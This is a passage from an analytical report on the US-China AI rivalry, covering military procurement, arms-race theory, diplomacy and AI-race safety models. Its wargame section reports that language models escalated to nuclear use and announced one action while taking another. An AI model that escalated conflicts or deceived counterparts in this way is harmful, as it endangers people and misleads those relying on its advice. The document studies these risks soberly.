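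The PLA's own purchasing notices provide more detail. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The three researchers work at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They used a language model to translate the requests, then read many of them by hand, checking the Chinese originals. The PLA asked for, among other things:

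- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles
- software that combines sonar, satellite images and video to find and track ships, submarines and vehicles
- decision-support tools that read news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension, and others that help commanders plan
- cyber tools that lure intruders into decoys and trace where an attack came from
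- a library of fake video, audio and images, with sources in at least ten languages

Most of the requests had small budgets, many allowed only three to six months for the work, and none was for a major weapons system. The PLA seems to be trying many ideas cheaply and looking beyond its traditional arms makers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 organisations among the winners of 2,857 AI-related contracts in the same two years.

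Procurement requests show what the PLA wants, but Probasco and her co-authors could not tell which projects worked or entered service. Some of what China has displayed publicly is real equipment, and some is only promised. Its military parade in September 2025 featured unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*. But the Pentagon judged the AI features that Chinese firms advertised at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow to be either aspirational or modest. Most of the unmanned systems on offer still needed people to fly them remotely, program fixed targets or give them extensive instructions. Chinese AI has improved a great deal in the two years since that show.

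Some of the PLA's effort relies on American technology. The PLA has requested chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, and DeepSeek models trained on American chips. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

### Who is reacting to whom?

An arms race in Huntington's sense requires each side to arm in response to the other. There is strong evidence that China is doing so. The Department of War's report on China describes the PLA as measuring its concepts and capabilities against the United States, its "strong enemy". The Pentagon has an interest in describing China that way, but Probasco and colleagues found support for the description in PLA purchasing notices, many of which requested technology to detect American ships and submarines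 or to counteract American satellites.

American documents are less direct. Hegseth's strategy uses the phrase "AI arms race" and calls for the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries, but it never names China. It attributes the race to the pace of commercial AI. DAWG has a link to China because it absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify the defence budget.

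Both militaries are also reacting to wars that other countries have fought. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, defended the drone request by saying drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The PLA has studied the war in Ukraine and brought more unmanned systems into its training. The two countries would probably buy large numbers of drones even if they were on good terms.

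The PLA has domestic reasons to want AI too. It doubts its officers' judgement and hopes that decision-support software will make up for their weaknesses. Some of its requests were for AI to monitor its own bases, and perhaps its own soldiers.

When the two sides respond to each other, they mostly respond to ordinary military strength. China would want to find American submarines even if the US Navy used no AI. There are signs of a response to AI itself. For example, Ender's Foundry, another of Hegseth's seven projects, builds simulations to keep US forces ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries". But nobody has shown a sequence in which one country's AI programme led the other to start a matching one, which then led to a third.

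The security dilemma fits this evidence better. Beijing sees American alliances, arms sales to Taiwan and missile deployments in the Philippines as attempts to contain it, so it can regard better surveillance of nearby seas as defensive. The Pentagon believes China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, so the same surveillance looks to Washington like preparation to protect an invasion fleet.

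### Scharre's spending test in 2026

Scharre argued in 2021 that military AI was not an arms race, mainly because spending was growing more slowly than Wallace's threshold of 10 percent a year after inflation.

The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, 42 percent more than the 2026 budget, which implies a 2026 budget of about $1.06 trillion. But Coons expects the final 2027 figure to be closer to $1 trillion. If he is right, American defence spending will hardly grow at all.

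China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since 2013, Xi Jinping's first full year as party leader. That is growth of roughly 6 percent a year, also below the threshold. Official figures may omit some spending. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reported a Washington consultancy's estimate that China spent $158 billion on military procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. If that is correct, the two countries are closer to military equality than their announced budgets suggest, but one year's figure doesn't show how fast spending is rising.

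Spending on AI has probably grown much faster than total military spending. The DAWG request alone was about eleven times Scharre's 2020 figure for American defence AI research. It made up 3.6 percent of the proposed budget, compared with 0.7 percent for AI research in 2020, though it also covered aircraft and maintenance. For China, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of records from 2020, when AI made up about 1.9 percent of public PLA contracts. The 2,857 awards in 2023 and 2024 suggest a large increase, but CSET counted them differently, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

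Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds by the test he chose, but that test may be a poor one for AI, because much of military AI is software and costs little compared with ships and aircraft. Putting a commercial model on three million people's computers could change how an army works without raising the defence budget much. Hegseth's strategy measures success by how quickly units adopt new systems, and the PLA's short deadlines suggest a similar concern with speed. In his 1958 essay, Huntington called races of this kind qualitative, meaning that rivals compete to introduce new types of weapons instead of building more of the old ones. He thought such races were less likely to end in war than races over numbers.

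### How military AI could make war more likely

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

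Hurrying can be reasonable because models improve so fast that a long approval process could leave soldiers with a less capable and less reliable one. Small trials can also expose a system's faults before an army depends on it. However, 30 days is little time to learn how a new model fails at military tasks, particularly tasks its developer never tested. An error in identifying a target may not be as easy to correct as one in a supply report. The PLA's three-to-six-month projects carry a similar risk if prototypes go into service without further testing.

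The Chinese requests also raise a separate worry, that AI systems will misread American actions. Suppose the United States moves an aircraft carrier to reassure an ally, and the president publicly says the move is defensive. A Chinese analyst might recognise the signal, but a PLA system that predicts events from news reports and social media might find a pattern that resembles the days before past attacks, and warn of war. Probasco and colleagues think Washington may need new ways of sending signals if Chinese leaders come to rely on such systems. Fake videos could make the problem worse, because a system that draws on the public internet would take them in too.

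Commanders can always overrule decision-support software, but this safeguard is weakest in an army that buys the software because it distrusts its commanders, and in a crisis that leaves them only minutes to decide. The software could also prevent mistakes, for example by flagging that a supposed missile launch appears on only one sensor. Whether it helps or harms overall will depend on how well it works and how much officers trust it, and there is little public evidence on either for the PLA. Probasco and her co-authors recommend that the two governments discuss responsible use of these systems, but doubt that talks would produce binding commitments.

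### What language models do in wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) is the best-known early experiment on whether language models escalate conflicts when put in charge of countries. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The paper tested five models, all now obsolete, in three scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

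A weakness of that design is the lack of human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) added them by giving 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then having language models simulate the experts' teams. The models agreed with the humans on many broad choices but could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, whereas in real teams a cautious member can slow the others down.

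Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. On each turn, a model could announce one action and take another, choosing from options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model gave in or withdrew, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive in games with a known deadline, which real crises often have.

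These experiments are better evidence about the advice an AI might give a commander than about whether it would start a nuclear war if it had the chance. A model may treat a game as fiction, and a game built around a ladder of escalation encourages players to escalate. Payne's models also made the decisions themselves, whereas the United States and China mostly describe AI as an adviser to human commanders. The results suggest that an AI's advice could be aggressive and could change sharply with details such as a deadline, so a military should test a model on crisis scenarios before relying on it.

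### The UN talks and the military AI summits

Other countries have tried to limit military AI through two sets of talks. The older talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The convention is a treaty that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Many states favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest.

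The treaty's members decide by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing can block a result. The United States has long argued that existing law is enough. China says it supports a ban, but only on "unacceptable" weapons, which it defines so narrowly that few militaries would want them. Its definition includes weapons that nobody can switch off once they start. Even if members agree on a draft, governments would still have to negotiate an actual treaty and ratify it.

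The second set of talks is a series of summits on responsible AI in the military (REAIM), which produce voluntary declarations. The United States and China both signed the first summit's declaration, but neither signed the third's. The United States has also come to oppose the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, after supporting one in 2023.

| Text | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
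| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, committee vote, November 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

In the UN committee, 156 countries voted for the resolution and five against. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Most governments want some limits on autonomous weapons, but the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, have not backed these broader texts. The main exception is the 2024 Biden-Xi statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

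## Are the two countries racing for the same thing?

The two countries' goals only partly overlap. The leading American AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most capable humans at most mental tasks. Many of their researchers expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to follow. The Chinese government is concentrating on getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. But several leading Chinese developers also want to build AGI, and the government could adopt that goal too.

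The value of a lead depends on what the countries are racing for. In a contest to make factories more productive, a lead of a few months is worth roughly a few months of extra profit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why people fear a race to superintelligence in particular. If AI systems can improve AI, each generation could build the next one faster, and a small lead might grow until one country could dominate the rest.

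### Official aims

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI, and compares the contest to the space race. A month later, China's State Council published its AI Plus policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

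| | US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | China's AI Plus, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main aim | Global dominance in AI | AI in use throughout the economy and society |
| Adoption targets | None | More than 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and 90% by 2030 |
| Government's main job | Remove regulation and speed up permits for data centres and power plants | Coordinate computing, data, finance and training |
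| Open-weight models | Encourage them | Encourage them |
| Other countries | Get allies to build on American technology | Help poorer countries develop AI |
| AGI or superintelligence | No mention | No mention |

The American and Chinese plans have more in common than Washington's talk of dominance suggests. The White House wants the most powerful models, but it also sees slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. The online summary of *America's AI Action Plan* attributes economic growth and new jobs to the uses of technology, a view a Chinese planner could also have expressed.

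The biggest difference is how the two governments define success. The United States wants to dominate AI, which it can only do if China doesn't, while China wants 90 percent adoption, which it could reach no matter what the United States does. But China's 2017 plan also sets a competitive goal of leading the world in AI innovation by 2030.

American leaders also disagree about what winning would mean. Under President Biden, several officials believed that AGI might come soon and give the first country to reach it a lasting advantage, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Some of President Trump's advisers doubted this. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Trump's own statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", does not define winning.

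In March 2026 China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, the national development plan for 2026 to 2030, which promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* notes that Beijing had never explicitly mentioned AGI in a national plan of this importance. But the Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", and a commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that Chinese AI plans had used it since 2017. The promise takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that most of the plan's content on AI development repeats AI Plus, sometimes almost word for word.

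The White House calls the US-China AI Dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name isn't evidence that the two countries share a goal. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi had simply agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

### Why China puts adoption first

Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, gave the economic case at a World Economic Forum panel in June 2026. According to Asia Times, he said China's greatest advantage lay in having more factories, more varied industries and business owners who watch their costs, and "was never about building the largest model". A factory that uses AI to make fewer faulty products earns more straight away. Zhu expected the companies that install systems, connect data and retrain workers to earn more than those that build the models. He thought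 American investors were betting on a few model companies, and Chinese investors on many factories and specialised uses.

Beijing also has political reasons to prefer adoption. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials want widespread AI that they can monitor and steer. A system much smarter than its operators would be hard to steer, which may be one reason Chinese leaders have not made AGI a national target.

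In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that widespread adoption of new technology decides which countries become great powers, challenging the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits American firms, which spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries with the help of a large supply of trained mechanical engineers. If AI works the same way, a country with thousands of ordinary engineers who can apply it could gain more than a country with the best laboratory.

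Ding thought China was worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it, and that the United States was better placed to spread AI, so his argument does not imply that China will win. China is trying to correct its weakness in spreading technology with AI Plus. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported in December that AI's "penetration rate" in China's key industries had passed 80 percent, citing the government's economic planners. Such a figure may count a factory with one AI inspection camera the same as a factory that uses AI throughout. Arcesati warned in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that the policy involves a lot of hype and is not guaranteed to succeed.

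AI could also break the historical pattern. Earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them and rebuild workplaces around them. AI agents may be able to do some of that work themselves. If so, the country with the best models could also adopt them fastest.

China can choose adoption and still compete. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that Washington is now less worried about China producing another OpenAI than about it finding its own way to industrialise AI. On this view, China could be the first to use AI on a massive scale, even if it doesn't build the strongest model first.

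### What Chinese developers are trying to build

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) have all said they want to build AGI, as Transformer acknowledges. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

Chinese developers have become more explicit about having AI build its successors. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported in November that Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but mostly not superintelligence. Wu is an exception. A company that wants models to train themselves may also be heading towards superintelligence, even if it doesn't use the word.

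Chinese researchers disagree more than their American counterparts about how to reach AGI. The dominant American view is that companies can get there by training language models with ever more compute. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, think true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, China's factories and robots would be part of its AGI research, so heavy spending on robots doesn't clearly show which goal China has chosen.

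### Money, chips and the army

The Chinese state is paying for much more than factory software. The State Council's AI Plus policy backs new AI chips, "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and long-term finance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment (roughly $140 billion). It also cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. By June 2026 China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.

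All of this would help a Chinese AGI project, but it would also help ordinary companies adopt AI. A government racing to build AGI would probably gather its scarce chips in a few places and give them to its best developers. As of early 2026, Transformer had found no concerted effort by Beijing to do that.

China's handling of Nvidia's H200 chips is stronger evidence. According to Fudan University, Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies by May 2026 to buy up to 75,000 of these powerful chips each, or around 750,000 in total. Nvidia had not delivered any by late May. The United States had attached conditions, including a share of the revenue and testing on American soil, and Beijing feared that the tests would allow tampering. Beijing had reason to object, but a government that expected superintelligence within a year or two would have had a strong reason to accept the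 chips anyway. Its caution suggests that it expects a long contest, in which independence from American suppliers matters more than speed.

The military evidence also points to wide use of AI. Janes reported that the Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, including unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese army's many small purchasing requests show that it wants AI badly, but the tools it asked for don't require AGI.

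### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, argued in a 2025 paper that the US-China race for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his reasoning that a "race needs at least two competitors trying to win". He finds the stronger versions of the story almost exclusively in the West. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mostly between American companies.

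He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably inadequate to reach it. They added that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. The closest thing to an official call for such a programme came from Washington, where a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

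Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is convincing about a government race to superintelligence but weaker about rivalry in general. China's 2017 plan, which first alarmed Washington, called AI a new focus of international competition. Chinese state media also use the language of a race, as when Global Times in July 2026 described the "AI race between the US and China" as moving to more hard-fought fronts. Some of his evidence is also out of date. On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival, according to jacquesthibs. The article makes it harder to claim that the Party ignores the possibility of superintelligence, though it doesn't show that Beijing wants it, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view.

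*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) questions whether anyone could win such a race. It argues that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader's progress often helps its rivals advance too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

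Whether the race has a finish line depends largely on whether recursive self-improvement would make the leader advance faster than others could copy. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because research tends to give diminishing returns and because chips and electricity would still limit progress. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be under way, given how much AI companies now rely on AI to write their code.

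### How the story could make itself true

Even a mistaken belief in a race can start one. Suppose American leaders believe that China is rushing to build superintelligence. They cut off its chips and announce that they intend to dominate. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is trying to hold their country back and put more money into AI, which Americans then cite as proof that they were right. Arbel and Tokson argue that this is how talk of a race can create the security dilemma it is supposed to describe. British experts gave a similar warning in a collection of essays from Cambridge, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

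One anecdote suggests that this is happening. When the White House released its Action Plan in July 2025, Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there complained that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. American chip controls have had a clearer effect. They gave China another reason to seek independence, and its Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve technological self-reliance. So far, American pressure has much more visibly pushed China to make its own chips than to pursue superintelligence.

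### Could Beijing change its mind?

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that supporters of racing often argue that China would race whatever the United States did. Nobody can show that this is true, but a more careful version of the argument doesn't depend on predicting what China will do. A government can change its intentions in weeks, while chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build. If the United States gave up its lead because Beijing seemed uninterested in superintelligence, it might be unable to recover if Beijing later became interested.

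Chinese policy can change quickly. AI agents became popular only a few months before the Five-Year Plan appeared, but its drafters still included them. Trivium China called the speed of such responses "sometimes startling".

But China would face the same delays, and it is already far behind in chips. Deciding to sprint would not give it the chips it needs, and the United States might notice if China began moving its chips into a few large projects. The United States could have little warning, though, if China stole an American model or found a much more efficient way to train its own.

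The argument also gives the United States a good reason to keep building power plants and chip factories, which a country cannot replace quickly. But a government could loosen safety rules quickly in an emergency, so the argument is a poor reason to abandon them.

### Who gains from the race story?

In the United States, AI companies have used the rivalry to ask for money and lighter regulation. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and cited the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

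The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The defence companies Palantir and Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won contracts worth up to $249 million.

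People can use the story to justify opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which loses sales when controls tighten, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Some people who spread the story had no obvious profit motive. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's strategy. Transformer discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is its main funder.

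These people's self-interest is a reason to check their claims about China against Chinese plans and spending, but it does not make those claims wrong. The plans and spending offer little support for the claim that the Chinese government is sprinting to superintelligence.

There is less evidence about who gains in China, where lobbying is less public. Huawei and other chipmakers benefit when Beijing treats dependence on American chips as a danger. State media also benefit from the story because they can present American alarm as proof of China's success. "The United States' panic makes sense," Global Times wrote in July. Companies and local governments can win money and approval from a national AI campaign, so they have a reason to exaggerate how much AI they use.

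### What the public and the experts think

The main surveys covered AI itself and reveal little about support for a race. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the survey, note that expected dates have moved much closer since then.

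*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults in May 2023, in which 61 percent thought AI threatened humanity's future. In 2024 Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent agreed, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos questioned roughly 1,000 people in each country. Its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the population, and some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Even so, the gap is large, and it means that the American public is more sceptical of AI even though the US government talks most about winning an AI race.

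## Does rivalry weaken AI safety?

Rivalry gives AI developers and governments a reason to take fewer precautions, especially when the contest is close and the rivals fear losing to each other. American companies still halted or delayed some work for safety reasons in 2026, though the delays were short. Rivalry's clearest effect so far has been on lawmaking, because leaders in Washington cite China when they resist binding rules.

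### A race with two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how a race can push sensible people into taking terrible risks. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

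A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It has two options:

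- Undercut the leader and win, which is worth about s − d.
- Let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s.

It will undercut when s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants to stay in front, so it settles at the highest level of safety that its rival has no reason to undercut:

s = d / e

If d/e is more than 1, the leader can afford complete safety. Armstrong and his co-authors reach the same result.

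If d = 0.2, the leader's advantage is worth a fifth of the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution. With e = 1, the leader settles at a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The trailing team could win only by cutting its safety to zero, which would guarantee a disaster. With e = 0.5, the leader settles at 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. The trailing team could still win by cutting its safety to 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because winning at that level is worth 0.2 to it and so is a victory for the leader (half of 0.4).

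The chance of disaster for other values:

| Leader's advantage | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d = 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| d = 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| d = 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody in this race wants a disaster, but each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the other, until neither can gain by cutting further. A longer lead and less hostility both make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce hostility by sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

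More teams usually make the race more dangerous. In one version of the model, where nobody knows how capable any team is, the chance of disaster can rise from 50 percent with two teams to 80 percent with five. The field is crowded. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

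In a real company, a lower s could mean less testing before release, fewer researchers working on alignment, or weaker protection for model weights. Rendall and his co-authors add that a race encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

The model's percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. It assumes that the race has a single winner, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and that precautions always cost speed. It also leaves out governments, which could set a minimum level of safety. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that a team needs some safety for its AI to be effective in the real world. If so, cutting precautions would eventually slow a team down, so teams would keep some of them. The assumption of a single winner matters even more. If rivals can soon copy a breakthrough, as Arbel and Tokson argue, a team loses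 less by coming second and has less reason to take risks to win.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters a great deal compared with skimping on safety. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

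| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about its position has less reason to cut corners on safety, because it can't tell whether doing so would change the result. If it knows its rival is just behind, it can see how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. But if it knows it has a long lead, it has less need to cut corners, which is why full information is safer than partial information in the second row.

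*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states competing over a dangerous military technology. It finds that these races are usually less risky when states know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong's model is the extreme case, because the team with the higher score always wins, so the two papers' findings conflict less than they appear to.

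It's hard to say what this implies for the United States and China. The narrow gap between their models could lead both to hurry, but because the gap in computing power is much wider, the United States might think it has time and China might think a sprint would be futile. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether governments think the contest is decisive, and American leaders disagree about that.

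Mistaken information has a clearer effect. A state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. Emery-Xu and his co-authors use the wartime race for the atomic bomb to show how information affects a race. Many Manhattan Project scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but the German programme never came close. American officials who believe Beijing is racing to build superintelligence could be making a similar mistake.

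The side that is behind may take the biggest risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. The laggard waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable, but a capable and very hostile laggard may not wait. It is therefore risky to assume that keeping China behind will keep it careful, particularly if the methods used to hold it back make it more hostile.

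In a race, safety research can increase the danger if it makes a technology just safe enough for a government to risk using. Suppose a government will accept up to a 30 percent chance of disaster to avoid losing. It won't use a technology that carries a 40 percent risk. If researchers reduce that risk to 25 percent, the government will use it, and the chance of disaster from the technology will rise from zero to 25 percent. Further research could still bring the risk close to zero.

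### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested real people, whereas formal models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but the risk to the person who chose it built up over time, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

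In the experiment, people's appetite for risk did not fully explain when they took the unsafe option. They tended to stick with their early choices, and they also responded to what their opponent did and to the fear of falling behind. The paper recommends that policymakers reduce competitive pressure as well as the risks individual developers take.

The participants played for themselves, and an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier mathematical model of AI races, also treats the risk as personal. A real disaster could hurt everyone, including careful developers. A company therefore has less reason to be careful than the participants did, because it would keep the profit from moving fast but bear only part of the harm. Unlike a participant in a short experiment, though, a company has lawyers, safety staff and a reputation to protect.

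### What companies' safety policies say about competitors

Some companies' safety policies account for rivalry. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version published in April 2025, allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so it may drop this clause.

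Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2024. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its pledge to hold back any model without adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while competitors continued. It still expected to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument for such clauses is strongest for misuse, because a company adds little protection by refusing to help with a cyberattack if criminals can already get that help from another company's model. It is weaker for loss of control, because each additional system that people cannot correct is a new danger, however many others exist. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than its rival is a useful limit. If two companies both kept such a promise, neither could be less safe than the other, but a third company without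 one could still lead both to lower their safeguards.

These clauses rest on a calculation that Roger Dearnaley set out in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if it gets there first, but only a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. Several companies can believe this about themselves at once, but at most one of them can be the safest. All of them will keep going, and the ones that are wrong will add to the danger.

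### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was "very substantial" because the top American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

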